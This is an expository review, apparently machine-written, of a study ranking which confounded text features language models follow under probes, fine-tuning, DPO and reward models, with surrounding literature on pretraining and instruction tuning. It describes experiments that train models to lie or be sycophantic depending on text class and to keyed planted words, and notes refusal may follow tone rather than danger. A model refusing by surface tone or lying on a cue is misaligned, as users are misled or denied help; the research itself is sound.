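In the main experiments, the classifier receives the passage and question as plain text. People normally use language models through a chat format, in which special markers separate the user's message from the assistant's reply. The author repeated the fine-tuning in this format on 100 pairs, with the passage and question as the user's message and the label as the reply. The same feature won in both formats for 91 of the pairs, and the margins in the two formats had a Pearson correlation of 0.91.

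Most of the nine disagreements involved near-ties or the random string, which behaved erratically. If the 100 pairs are typical of all 663, the agreement rate across the full set is probably between 84 and 95 per cent. The chat markers surround the passage in both classes, so this test shows that the ranking holds in a different setting, but it doesn't measure how strong the markers would be as a competing feature.

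Choosing a label is also an unusual task for a language model, and a feature might determine labels without affecting how the model writes. To test this, the author taught the model to behave differently on the two classes of text. In separate versions, the model learned to be cheerful or gloomy, truthful or lying, and sycophantic or candid, depending on the class. If the examples pair cheerful answers with Spanish code and gloomy answers with English prose, the model's answer to English code again shows which feature it follows.

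The inheritance margin summarises how often the trained behaviour follows the feature that won the labelling contest. If *r* is the proportion of cases in which it does, the margin is 2*r* − 1. This equals +1 if the behaviour always follows that feature, 0 if it does so half the time and −1 if it always follows the other feature. Despite its name, the inheritance margin is not measured in nats.

When the two features in a pair differed widely in strength, the same feature always won on both the labels and the behaviour. The inheritance margin for these pairs was +0.80, which means the behaviour followed the winning feature in about 90 per cent of cases. Three behaviours that matter for safety showed the same tendency. The margin was +0.83 for refusal (about 92 per cent), +0.60 for caution (about 80 per cent) and +0.56 for disclosure (about 78 per cent).

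If all the dangerous requests in a refusal training set have the same tone, and tone is a stronger feature than danger, the model may learn to refuse requests based on their tone. The labelling contests would have predicted this for features that are clearly separated in strength. They would be much less useful for features that are close, because these summaries leave out such pairs.

Preference training gave nearly the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. On well-separated pairs, both methods produced the same winner, with inheritance margins of +0.80 for DPO and +0.81 for fine-tuning.

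The author also trained a reward model, which learns to score answers according to people's preferences. Developers use such scores to train other models. In the training examples, the better answers also differed from the worse ones in style. The style features that won the labelling contests also dominated the scores, though the author gives no figure for this agreement. A model trained on these scores would presumably acquire the same preference, but the study didn't test this.

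The winning feature mostly stayed the same under other variations, such as whether the model chose between X and Y, M and N, or yes and no, or answered in its own words.

In-context learning provides weaker support for this order. With 32 pairs, the order it produced correlated with the fine-tuning order at about 0.63. The margins were about a sixth as large, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify from examples in its prompt, so a larger model would be a better test. This limitation matters for questions about pretrained models, because in-context learning would test their answers without further training.

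The ranking did not extend cleanly from two correlated features to six. With six, the probe and fine-tuning results matched only partly, depending on which layer the probe used. Real training sets rarely differ in only two ways. Harmful requests, for example, may differ from harmless ones in topic, length, tone and source at once, and the strongest feature in pairwise tests may not dominate when several features vary together.

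### Pretrained or instruction-tuned?

The main ranking may not describe a pretrained model. Alibaba's Qwen team adds "-Base" to the names of its pretrained Qwen3 models and omits the suffix for models that have also had post-training. A copy of the Hugging Face description of Qwen3-1.7B lists both pretraining and post-training. The team publishes the pretrained version separately as Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a name the feature-strength study never uses.

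The study refers to probes on "the base model's activations", which could equally mean the pretrained version or the model before the study's own fine-tuning. The lack of chat formatting doesn't settle the question, since one can also give plain text to an instruction-tuned model.

The Qwen3-32B model in the cross-model check was almost certainly the post-trained one. Qwen has reported test results for a pretrained version, but Hugging Face users were asking for it soon after the release and were still asking about six months later. The study could hardly have used that version without access to unreleased weights. If Qwen kept the same naming rule for its later models, Qwen3.6-27B was post-trained as well.

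Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 follow the opposite convention, with "Instruct" in the names of the tuned versions. Taken literally, the names in the study would mean that it compared an instruction-tuned Qwen model with pretrained Llama and OLMo models. The high correlations would then suggest that the order holds both across families and in pretrained models without instruction tuning. For fine-tuned classifiers, the correlations with Llama and OLMo were 0.86 and 0.87, in the middle of the range for the Qwen models, so there is no sign that the two groups differ.

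This inference holds only if the author used the names in their usual sense. Even then, the comparison changes both model family and instruction tuning, and their effects could partly cancel. Running the same 663 pairs in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base would directly test the effect of instruction tuning. Until then, the ranking is best read as evidence about language models in general, probably including pretrained ones.

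### How far to trust the ranking

The study is a forum post, and its author describes it as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme research update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The author designed the experiments and wrote the text, while AI systems did most of the work, partly through an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The AI systems often misunderstood instructions or left tasks unfinished.

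To check the results, the author read the systems' reports, ran an automated reviewer and confirmed on a sample that the released code reproduced the main numbers, but did not review the code in detail. Reproducing a number does not rule out a bug, because a faulty program produces the same wrong number every time. The author thinks there is about an 80 per cent chance that the overall story is correct, but expects at least one individual conclusion to be wrong.

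The text contains several inconsistencies, as one would expect from such a process. One passage refers to tests on six other models, but the appendix names only five. The feature for mentioning a city is initially contrasted with mentioning a different city, and later with not mentioning the city at all. These two versions could differ considerably in strength, since the first requires the model to distinguish between names and the second only requires it to detect one.

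A more serious discrepancy is that the author says in one place that the check across model families used an earlier list of 21 features, and in another that it used all 37. Planted marks and safety-relevant features were mostly added later, so if the check covered only the first 21, we could learn little from it about whether lying is weak or planted words are strong in other families.

The probe results probably cover all 37 features rather than only the first 21. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe and fine-tuning orders correlated at 0.87 for the first 21 features but only 0.63 for all 37. The probe orders in three of the other models correlated with Qwen3-1.7B's fine-tuning order at 0.65 to 0.71, which is about as low as the full list would predict, and the text explicitly mentions all 37 features there. For the fine-tuned models, no similar comparison shows which list was used. The tests of generated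 behaviour, reward models and DPO used the shorter list, so they probably leave out most of the planted marks and safety-relevant features.

Passage length, topic and paragraph layout are simpler possible explanations for the ranking, but they predict the winner of a contest little or no better than chance. Length was right 53 per cent of the time and the other two 50 per cent. A predictor based only on which words occur was right about 67 per cent of the time. The author attributes this to pairs such as Spanish and English, which naturally have different vocabularies. The words are part of the feature in those cases, so the result isn't necessarily a flaw.

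The author worries most about the passages. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of them, with a requested value for each of the two features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, checked that each passage had those values. The author looked at only some of the passages. Both models might treat sycophancy as narrower or milder than it is in real conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would then approve the kind of passages that Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to produce. A feature's strength would partly reflect how vividly Claude Haiku 4.5 expresses it.

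Even if model families agree on the ranking, it may still reflect unnoticed differences between the passages. The Qwen3.6-27B run reused the original passages, and the other cross-model runs probably did too. If the Spanish passages differ from the English ones in something besides language, Llama and Qwen models can both respond to that difference, and their rankings will agree because of it rather than because of the language.

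## Why do probes and fine-tuned models rank features differently?

In the feature-strength study, the probe and fine-tuning rankings of 37 features have a correlation of 0.63, and a feature's position typically differs by about nine places between them. For the first 21 features, the correlation is 0.87 and the typical difference is about three places. The two methods disagree most about the features added later, including the planted marks, many of which are much stronger in fine-tuning.

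Noise probably accounts for little of the difference in rankings, because each method orders the features fairly consistently. Strengths recalculated with one pair left out correctly predicted which feature would win that pair for 92.4 per cent of pairs in fine-tuning and 96.5 per cent with the probe.

The study used three kinds of classifier:

| Classifier | Text given to the model | What determines the label | Do the model's weights change? |
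|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probe | Passage only | Activations averaged over all tokens | No |
| Answer-position probe | Passage and question | Activations at the last token before the answer | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Passage and question | The model's probabilities for the two letters | Yes |

The correlations above compare the fine-tuned model with the averaged probe, which is the simplest of the three. A few lines of algebra are enough to predict most of its behavior.

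### What an averaged probe learns

A passage's averaged activation is a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Suppose that changing a passage from English to Spanish shifts this point by a vector **a**, and changing it from prose to code shifts it by a vector **b**. If **m** is the midpoint of all the passages, the four kinds of passage have these average positions:

- Spanish code: **m** + (**a** + **b**)/2
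- English prose: **m** − (**a** + **b**)/2
- Spanish prose: **m** + (**a** − **b**)/2
- English code: **m** − (**a** − **b**)/2

The training examples are Spanish code, labelled X, and English prose, labelled Y. The simplest probe uses the direction from the average of class Y to the average of class X, which is **a** + **b**. It scores a new passage by taking the dot product of this direction and the passage's displacement from **m**, which means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. It labels the passage X if the score is positive and Y if it is negative.

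Spanish prose is a conflict case, and its average score is

(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**)/2 = (|**a**|² − **a**·**b** + **b**·**a** − |**b**|²)/2 = (|**a**|² − |**b**|²)/2.

The two cross terms cancel, so the angle between the vectors doesn't matter. If **a** has length 3 and **b** has length 2, Spanish prose scores (9 − 4)/2 = 2.5 and gets X, the label paired with Spanish in training. English code scores −2.5 and gets Y, the label paired with English. The probe classifies both by language because language shifts the activations further.

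Reversing the orientation doesn't change the score. If the training examples are Spanish prose and English code, the direction becomes **a** − **b**, and Spanish code becomes a conflict case with a score of (**a** − **b**) · (**a** + **b**)/2 = 2.5. This fits the study's finding that the winner reverses almost only in fine-tuning.

The algebra also explains why one strength per feature works so well for this probe. A feature's strength is half the squared length of its shift, here 4.5 for language and 2 for code, and the margin between two features is the difference between their strengths. Multiplying the score by a constant converts it to nats.

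To test this, the study measured each feature's shift directly, as the difference in average activation between passages with and without the feature, balancing the partner feature so that its effect cancelled out. The size of the shift predicted the feature's strength in the probe well, even for unusual features such as capitals, leetspeak and the planted random string. The fit isn't perfect, and the relation bends slightly when the margins are large.

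### When the derivation fails

The derivation assumes that the shifts are additive, so that Spanish moves code and prose in the same way. This probably isn't exactly true, because programming keywords often stay in English. The average margin is still correct if **a** is the average of the two shifts, because the discrepancy pushes both conflict cases towards the same label, which raises one margin and lowers the other by the same amount. The study did find uneven margins, with a median gap of 1.3 nats between the two conflict cases, but neither the features' strengths nor their overlap predicted which case would have the larger margin.

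Additivity matters more when we compare pairs of features. If Spanish shifts the activations by one amount when paired with code and by another when paired with lying, no single strength for language can be exactly right for both pairs.

Another assumption is that the probe is strongly regularised, meaning that its training heavily penalises large weights. Such a probe points roughly along the difference between the class averages. With a weaker penalty, its direction can also depend on how much passages vary in each direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a logistic-regression probe learns from all the training activations, so it may separate the classes better than the line between their averages does.

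This can change which feature wins. Suppose the shifts for language and code are perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 2 as before. If passages of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 3 along the language direction but only 1 along the code direction, the shifts are 1 and 2 standard deviations long. The same algebra, with lengths measured relative to the spread, gives Spanish prose a score of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, so code wins.

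*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction in which a model represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction a probe uses to detect it. The two are guaranteed to align closely only if both vectors have lengths near 1. Regularisation limits the length of the probe's vector but not the length of the shift that represents the feature, so the proof doesn't guarantee the close match found in the feature-strength study, and other probes might not show it.

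### Other evidence that probes follow large shifts

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested a similar idea in small networks. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had to output an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly on new data. Yet according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over half of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one only about 5 per cent.

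The researchers then froze such networks and trained new classifiers on their activations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers relied strongly on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive, but relied on the two about equally when both were only weakly predictive. The derivation gives a similar pattern, because the class averages move closer together as the features become less predictive, which shrinks every margin.

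Probes trained without labels also tend to find the most salient feature. One method turns each prompt into two versions with opposite answers, takes the difference between their activations, and uses the direction in which these differences vary most. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most methods of this kind found the most salient feature instead of the one the prompt indicated.

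A less controlled example comes from probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that the probes' agreement with the true grades, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.587 to 0.379 on collections of texts they hadn't trained on. Their average advantage over a baseline fell from 0.141 to 0.043. The paper attributes this to the probes relying on language and topic. That would fit the high rank of language in the feature-strength study, but the collections differ in many ways and the experiment didn't test language against proficiency directly.

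### Why averaging weakens a planted word

An averaged probe gives every token equal weight. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, and writing it in Spanish shifts the activations at every token by a vector of length 3. The average also shifts by 3, which gives language a strength of 4.5. Now suppose a planted word shifts the activations by the same length, but only at its own token. The average shifts by only 3/200, or 0.015. Strength is proportional to the square of the shift, so the word is 40,000 times weaker than language. Even if the shift at its token were 20 times longer, the word would still be 100 times weaker.

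In real models, a planted word can also change the activations at every later token through attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from earlier tokens when processing the current one. The dilution is therefore smaller than in this example, but the direction of the effect is the same.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The harmful part of a long prompt may be only a small share of the text, so one design uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average. On long prompts, it worked better than probes that average.

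The best way to reduce a text to one set of activations depends on the property being measured. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares three methods for measuring environmental, social and governance content: taking the last token's activations, averaging activations across all tokens, and taking the maximum of each activation across the tokens. The last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

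These experiments measured how accurately probes detect one property, so they don't show which of two confounded features would win. But they suggest that planted words rank low in the averaged probe partly because of the averaging. Repeating the 663 contests with a maximum instead of an average would test this with little compute, since the language model wouldn't need further training.

Dilution is a less convincing explanation for why the lying feature is weak, because making losing features such as lying more intense throughout the passage barely changed the probe's margins.

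### Activations at the answer position

A language model predicts its next token from the activations at the current position, so anything in the passage that influences its choice between X and Y must have reached the last token of the prompt. If attention has carried information about a planted word there, that information isn't diluted by averaging with the other 199 tokens.

Activation differences at this position have a correlation of 0.85 with the fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage. The typical error in rank falls from about nine places to six.

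Feature rankings from answer-position probes in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B correlated with the fine-tuning order of Qwen3-1.7B at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for averaged probes in those models. These answer-position probes also predicted the fine-tuning order better than an averaged probe in Qwen3-1.7B itself.

It is less clear why the answer-position probe does better. It uses the full prompt, including the question about categories X and Y, while the averaged probe uses the passage alone. The improvement might come from the position, the question or both. Testing an averaged probe on the full prompt and a probe on the passage's last token would separate these explanations.

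There is some independent evidence that the order of features can change on the way to the output. Lampinen and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to answer several questions about English sentences. In these networks, an encoder processed the sentence and a decoder produced the answers. Sentence structure explained the most variance in the encoder's final activations, but just before the output, two features that identified particular nouns explained the largest shares. In a simpler task with strings of letters, features that involved more letters generally had larger effects on the encoder's activations, but the pattern near the output was less clear.

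These networks have a separate encoder, unlike the Qwen models, and they learned to report every feature. Still, they show that ranking features by size can give different orders at two places in the same network.

### What fine-tuning adds

Even the answer-position probe doesn't fully predict how fine-tuned models rank features, perhaps because it measures the model before training. Fine-tuning can change which earlier tokens the model attends to. If a planted word always accompanies label X, a small change in attention could bring much more information about that word to the answer position. The shift the word caused there before training would then underestimate how much the trained model relies on it.

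The feature-strength study similarly suggests that fine-tuning may rely on attention to trigger words that occupy only a small part of the passage. This is a conjecture, as the study couldn't determine what causes the difference and didn't test the role of attention. One test would be to take a model that relies on the planted word "walnut", block attention from the answer position to that word, and check whether the margin collapses. Later tokens may already have absorbed the information, so the experiment would need to block those routes as well.

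The conjecture also can't explain every mark a program can apply. Leetspeak and capitals cover the whole passage, so the averaged probe can detect them without relying on attention.

What a model learns in fine-tuning is sometimes close to what a probe can read. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied how models learn new facts that depend on facts they already know. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places, without telling it the rule, and tested it on the rest. A model that had learned that Paris goes with "crab" should then choose "crab" for Munich.

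Before fine-tuning, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the original answer from the activations at the last token of the place name. The probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the fine-tuned model generalised. Across 70 relations, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 within each of 11 models, which included both pretrained and post-trained ones. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how often the names appeared in pretraining text.

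The fine-tuned models' wrong answers also matched the probe's top answers more often than those the pretrained model favoured. To compare them, the researchers translated each wrong label back to the answer it stood for, such as "Asia" when a model labelled Munich "zebra". The structure of the activations before fine-tuning therefore seems to limit what fine-tuning can easily learn.

Mehri and Schütze's result is compatible with the weak agreement in the feature-strength study. They read the activations at one relevant token, so averaging didn't dilute the signal. They also chose the best layer for each relation and rescaled the activations so that directions with a large spread didn't dominate. Finally, they measured whether the model learned one available rule, while the contests measure which of two rules it prefers. Together, the results suggest that a probe can predict fine-tuning quite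 well if it reads the right position, and that averaging discards much of the relevant information.

### How the order changes with depth

The probe's order also depends on the layer. When the author trained probes at each layer, most features kept roughly the same rank, but a few changed a lot. Language ranked fairly high in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle and reached its highest rank near the end. Argumentative structure did the opposite, rising from a low rank to near the top in the middle layers. Source code ranked lower in the late layers than in the early ones. The author interprets this to mean that the middle layers deal with more abstract properties of a text.

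Other research supports the late rise of language better than its early strength:

- *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text and found that accuracy fell in the middle layers and stayed high in the final ones. The pattern held across model families. In the early stages of pretraining, accuracy was high in every layer, so the dip in the middle develops as the model learns.
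- *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) split the activations of Llama 3.2 1B into about two million components and found 540 that were specific to particular languages. Most were in the middle to late layers, while components shared by 9 to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers.
- *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that language-specific information in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was concentrated in layers 16 to 32, the second half of the model.

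Only the first of these shows a dip in the middle layers. In the other two, languages become more distinct with depth, which gives no reason to expect language to be strong in the early layers. But this isn't a direct contradiction, because counting language-specific components is different from measuring how far a change of language shifts the average activation.

Martins and Dunn's *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (October 2026) casts doubt on how large the dip is. They trained a classifier to identify about 200 languages from the averaged activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a pretrained model. They measured its accuracy with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a score of at most 1. The average score was 0.91 in the first layer and at least 0.88 in all 16 layers. For Spanish, it rose from 0.93 in the first layer to 0.97 in the middle ones.

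They also compared European Parliament sentences with their translations. In layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98 per cent of the Spanish and Portuguese sentences were closest to the average for their own language, even though the content was the same in all three languages tested. The groups overlapped slightly more in layer 8 than in layer 16.

Language can remain this easy to identify even when a probe that could use either language or another feature follows the other feature. Suppose that between an early layer and a middle one, the shift for language shrinks from 3 to 1.5, while the shift for argumentative structure grows from 1 to 2. The score in favour of language falls from (9 − 1)/2 = 4 to (2.25 − 4)/2, or about −0.9, so the probe now follows argumentative structure. But a probe trained on language alone would still identify it almost perfectly if passages vary little along the language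 direction. Martins and Dunn also standardised the activations separately for each layer, which would hide a change in the overall size of the shift.

The fall in the middle layers therefore means that language is weaker relative to other features, not that the model no longer represents it. A developer who trains a detector on a middle layer also can't assume that features rank in the same order there as in other layers.

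### Which ranking describes the model?

The averaged probe measures how far a feature shifts the activations across a whole passage. This is useful to anyone about to train such a probe on confounded examples, but a large shift doesn't make a feature important to the model. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by adding small vectors to their networks' activations. They could reverse a network's answer about either feature without affecting its answer about the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller vector. The hard feature had only a small effect on the activations, but it fully determined one of the outputs.

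The fine-tuning ranking is closer to the model's behaviour, because the model itself produces the label. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the ranking reflects both the training procedure and the features the model relied on beforehand. A word that had little effect on the original model's output in most contexts might determine the fine-tuned model's label after a few hundred training examples in which that word predicts the label.

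The answer-position probe avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights, but it adds a classifier that isn't part of the model. The probe can show that a feature is present at the answer position, but not that the model's choice depends on it. In-context learning would avoid both problems, but Qwen3-1.7B could barely do it.

Neither ranking alone therefore shows how salient a feature is to the model. Both probes and fine-tuned models usually give a high rank to the prompt's language and a low rank to lying, so these results are more likely to reflect properties of the model itself than the rank of a planted word is.

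## How do pretraining and instruction tuning shape these preferences?

The preference for language over lying probably exists before anyone trains a classifier. It could come from pretraining, which shapes how a model represents each feature, or from instruction tuning, which rewards certain ways of responding. Researchers study pretraining by training models on different amounts of text and testing which features they follow. They study instruction tuning by comparing pretrained models with tuned ones, though the two often differ in other ways.

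### How much text does a model need before it prefers grammar?

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned models to sort sentences into two classes that differed in both a grammatical feature and a surface feature. They paired each of four grammatical features, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", with each of five surface features, which gave 20 tasks. The surface features were length, title case, whether the sentence contained "the", whether it began with "the" and whether "the" came before "a".

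In one task, every training sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains "the". Sentences in the second class have neither property, but they do contain an "-ing" verb that isn't the main verb, so a model has to find the main verb to follow the grammatical rule. A conflict case has only one of the two properties. The test sentences also differ in structure from the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by recognising a template.

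The models were versions of RoBERTa, an English model from 2019 trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. The researchers pretrained three models on each of four amounts of text, from 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public version, RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

They scored each model by the Matthews correlation between its labels on the conflict cases and the grammatical rule's labels. Like the inheritance margin, the score is +1 for a model that always follows grammar and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. Unlike a margin in nats, it doesn't measure the model's confidence.

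A model can't prefer a feature it can't detect, so the researchers first trained each model on each feature without a competing feature. Even models pretrained on little text learned most of the features, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on adjectives and one sentence construction. The researchers left out results for features that a model had failed to learn.

When the two features always occurred together, the models with up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. RoBERTa-base was the only one that followed grammar with some regularity, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time. To measure how firm these preferences were, the researchers replaced up to 1 per cent of the training data with conflict cases labelled by grammar:

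| Words of pretraining text | Share of conflict cases at which grammar overtakes the surface feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already under way at 0% |

The preference therefore shifts somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words, long after the models learn to detect the features. The researchers tested no models within that range. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages, unlike the other models, and the researchers chose model sizes separately for each amount of text. More text is probably the main cause of the shift, since the smaller models show the same trend, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the other differences.

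Whether models favoured grammar depended on the surface feature it was paired with. Most models relied on grammar rather than sentence length, even when the training data had no examples where the two conflicted. RoBERTa-base usually ignored the word "the", though its presence predicted the label perfectly. But most models strongly preferred title case to grammar. Similarly, leetspeak, which also changes characters throughout a text, ranked near the top in the August 2026 feature-strength study.

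Although today's models train on far more than 30 billion words, the 2026 ranking doesn't show a shift from surface features to meaning, since language and leetspeak still rank above lying. Grammar, too, is about form, and a model needs it constantly to predict words. Warstadt and colleagues also tried a feature closer to meaning, whether a sentence contained a pair of antonyms, but dropped it because only RoBERTa-base could learn it. They suggest that features requiring knowledge of the world take more data to learn and to prefer. Lying may be such a feature, and the gain for harmfulness in Qwen3.6-27B would fit this.

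### Extractability and evidence

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses two quantities to try to predict which feature a model will follow. Evidence is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature occurs without the intended one. When this share is zero, the examples are fully confounded. Extractability is how easily a model learns to detect a feature, measured by the feature's minimum description length (MDL).

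To understand MDL, imagine sending the labels of a data set to someone who already has the texts. The first block of labels costs one bit each. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability *q* then costs −log₂ *q* bits. If the first block has *n* labels, the total is

MDL = *n* − Σ log₂ *q*,

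where the sum runs over all the later labels. A label predicted with 99 per cent confidence costs about 0.01 bits, a coin toss costs 1 bit, and a label to which the classifier gave only 1 per cent costs 6.6 bits. A feature that the classifier learns quickly therefore has a low MDL, while one that it learns only after thousands of examples has a high MDL, even if the final accuracy is the same.

The researchers divided the MDL of the spurious feature by that of the intended one. A ratio above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract. They then fine-tuned models for each of their 20 feature pairs, with evidence increasing from 0 to 50 per cent, and recorded the smallest amount of evidence at which a model classified almost perfectly.

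The easier the intended feature was to extract, the less evidence the models needed to follow it. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required evidence was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was much easier to extract than the other, models followed it without any evidence. GPT-2, the only one of the four trained purely to predict the next token, has the weakest correlation. But with 20 pairs, standard 95 per cent confidence intervals are about −0.07 to −0.77 for GPT-2 and −0.59 to −0.93 for BERT, so the two correlations may not differ.

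This result is compatible with the evidence from Warstadt and colleagues, who concluded that pretraining mainly teaches models which features matter, because even models with little pretraining could extract most of them. They checked this by measuring accuracy after training on thousands of examples, so two models could both pass even if one needed 100 examples to learn the feature and the other needed 5,000. More pretraining may simply help models learn grammar from fewer examples, which would produce the same shift in preference. Measuring the MDL of each feature in the models pretrained on 1 million to 1 billion words would test this.

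Although Lovering and colleagues describe extractability as something probes measure, training their classifiers could change all of the model's weights. Their measurement is therefore closer to fine-tuning on one feature than to the linear probes in the 2026 study, which read fixed activations. This makes extractability a good candidate for predicting the results of fine-tuning, including the strength of planted words. But it explains less, because it predicts what a model learns from two features based on how fast the model learns each one alone, and leaves open why the model learns some features faster. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that extractability causes the preference. One could test this by first training a model to detect the weaker feature and then testing again which of the two it prefers.

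### The same test with rewards

Much of the training after pretraining uses reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with GPT-2 and proximal policy optimisation, a method that makes highly rewarded outputs more probable in small steps. The model received the beginning of a film review with certain marks added. The model earned a reward for continuing with positive text if the intended feature was present, and with negative text if it was absent. A separate model scored how positive the continuation was.

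In one task, the intended feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the rival was the word "A" at the start. In the confounded training prompts, a review began with either "A film review" or "Movie review". The other tasks used symbols, ratings or the number of spaces. Four of them show the pattern:

| Intended feature | Rival | MDL ratio | Evidence needed to stop following the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
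| An even number of spaces | A dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A dash at the start | An even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

In the two tasks that include the dash, the model learned it without any evidence when it was the intended feature, but needed half the training data to disregard it when it was the rival. Extractability therefore predicts preferences under reinforcement learning too, at least in this small model. A larger version of GPT-2 and a second set of tasks, based on toxic text, gave similar results. However, the researchers discarded runs where the model failed to learn a good policy even for prompts with neither feature, so the results apply only to successful training.

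When prompts contained only the intended feature, the ratings task was the only one where more evidence consistently helped. This isn't surprising, because the training data also fit a third rule, which is to write positive text only when the dollar sign and the hash sign are both present. That rule gives the right result for prompts with both signs, with only the hash sign, and with neither. Training never included prompts with only the dollar sign, so nothing ruled it out.

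The same gap affects the natural-language experiments of Lovering and colleagues. Their test sentences never had the intended feature alone, so a model that required both features would have scored perfectly. Warstadt and colleagues avoided this by including both kinds of conflict case in training and testing.

### Which rule does a model infer from examples in its prompt?

In-context learning gives more direct evidence about pretraining than fine-tuning does, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Si and colleagues gave two versions of GPT-3 a prompt with 16 confounded examples, eight for each label, and tested the models on 1,200 conflict cases. They averaged the results over three random sets of examples and corrected for any general tendency to answer 0 or 1.

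The GPT-3 model davinci was only pretrained, while text-davinci-002 also had instruction tuning. On reviews, both generally followed sentiment rather than length, final punctuation, capitalised words or particular words such as "food". On online comments, neither showed a clear preference between toxicity and features such as length or the group a comment mentioned.

Davinci and text-davinci-002 differed on tasks with two texts. In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the question-answering task, it reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question. Davinci tended to follow shallow features, such as whether the words of one text also occurred in the other, while text-davinci-002 always followed the intended task.

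The obvious explanation is that instruction tuning taught the model to look for the intended task. It may have done this narrowly, by including similar tasks. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) warns against comparing pretrained and tuned models directly because tuning on one inference task probably helps with others. Davinci may also have been unable to judge inference reliably from 16 examples, in which case its reliance on shallow features would reflect inability more than preference. Si and colleagues chose these large models because smaller ones often did no better than chance on such tasks.

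A more serious problem is that the two versions also had different pretraining data, as Si and colleagues acknowledge. In *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) say that text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002, and estimate that source code made up about 20 per cent of that model's pretraining data. The preference for the intended task could therefore come from pretraining on code instead of instruction tuning.

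Their own experiments make this plausible. They gave models eight examples of turning statements into questions, such as "The cat has eaten" into "Has the cat eaten?" The examples fit both a grammatical rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a positional rule, which moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules conflict on "The cat that has slept hasn't eaten", where the grammatical rule gives "Hasn't the cat that has slept eaten?" and the positional rule moves "has". In a similar task, models had to change verbs from past to present tense.

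Code-davinci-002, which had no instruction tuning, did better overall than all the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, including text-davinci-002. Size explained little, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 outperformed Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Training on code seemed to help in the Llama family too, but the researchers used an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama, so that comparison doesn't separate the effect of code from that of instruction tuning. In a finding the researchers call preliminary, text-davinci-003, which had reinforcement learning from human feedback, did as well as the other GPT-3.5 models on ordinary test sentences but worse on conflict cases than models tuned on human demonstrations.

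These tasks test grammar, and instruction data probably contain more inference tasks than exercises in moving auxiliary verbs. Instruction tuning might therefore still explain the result on sentence pairs. But we can't attribute text-davinci-002's preferences to instruction tuning until someone compares models that share the same pretraining.

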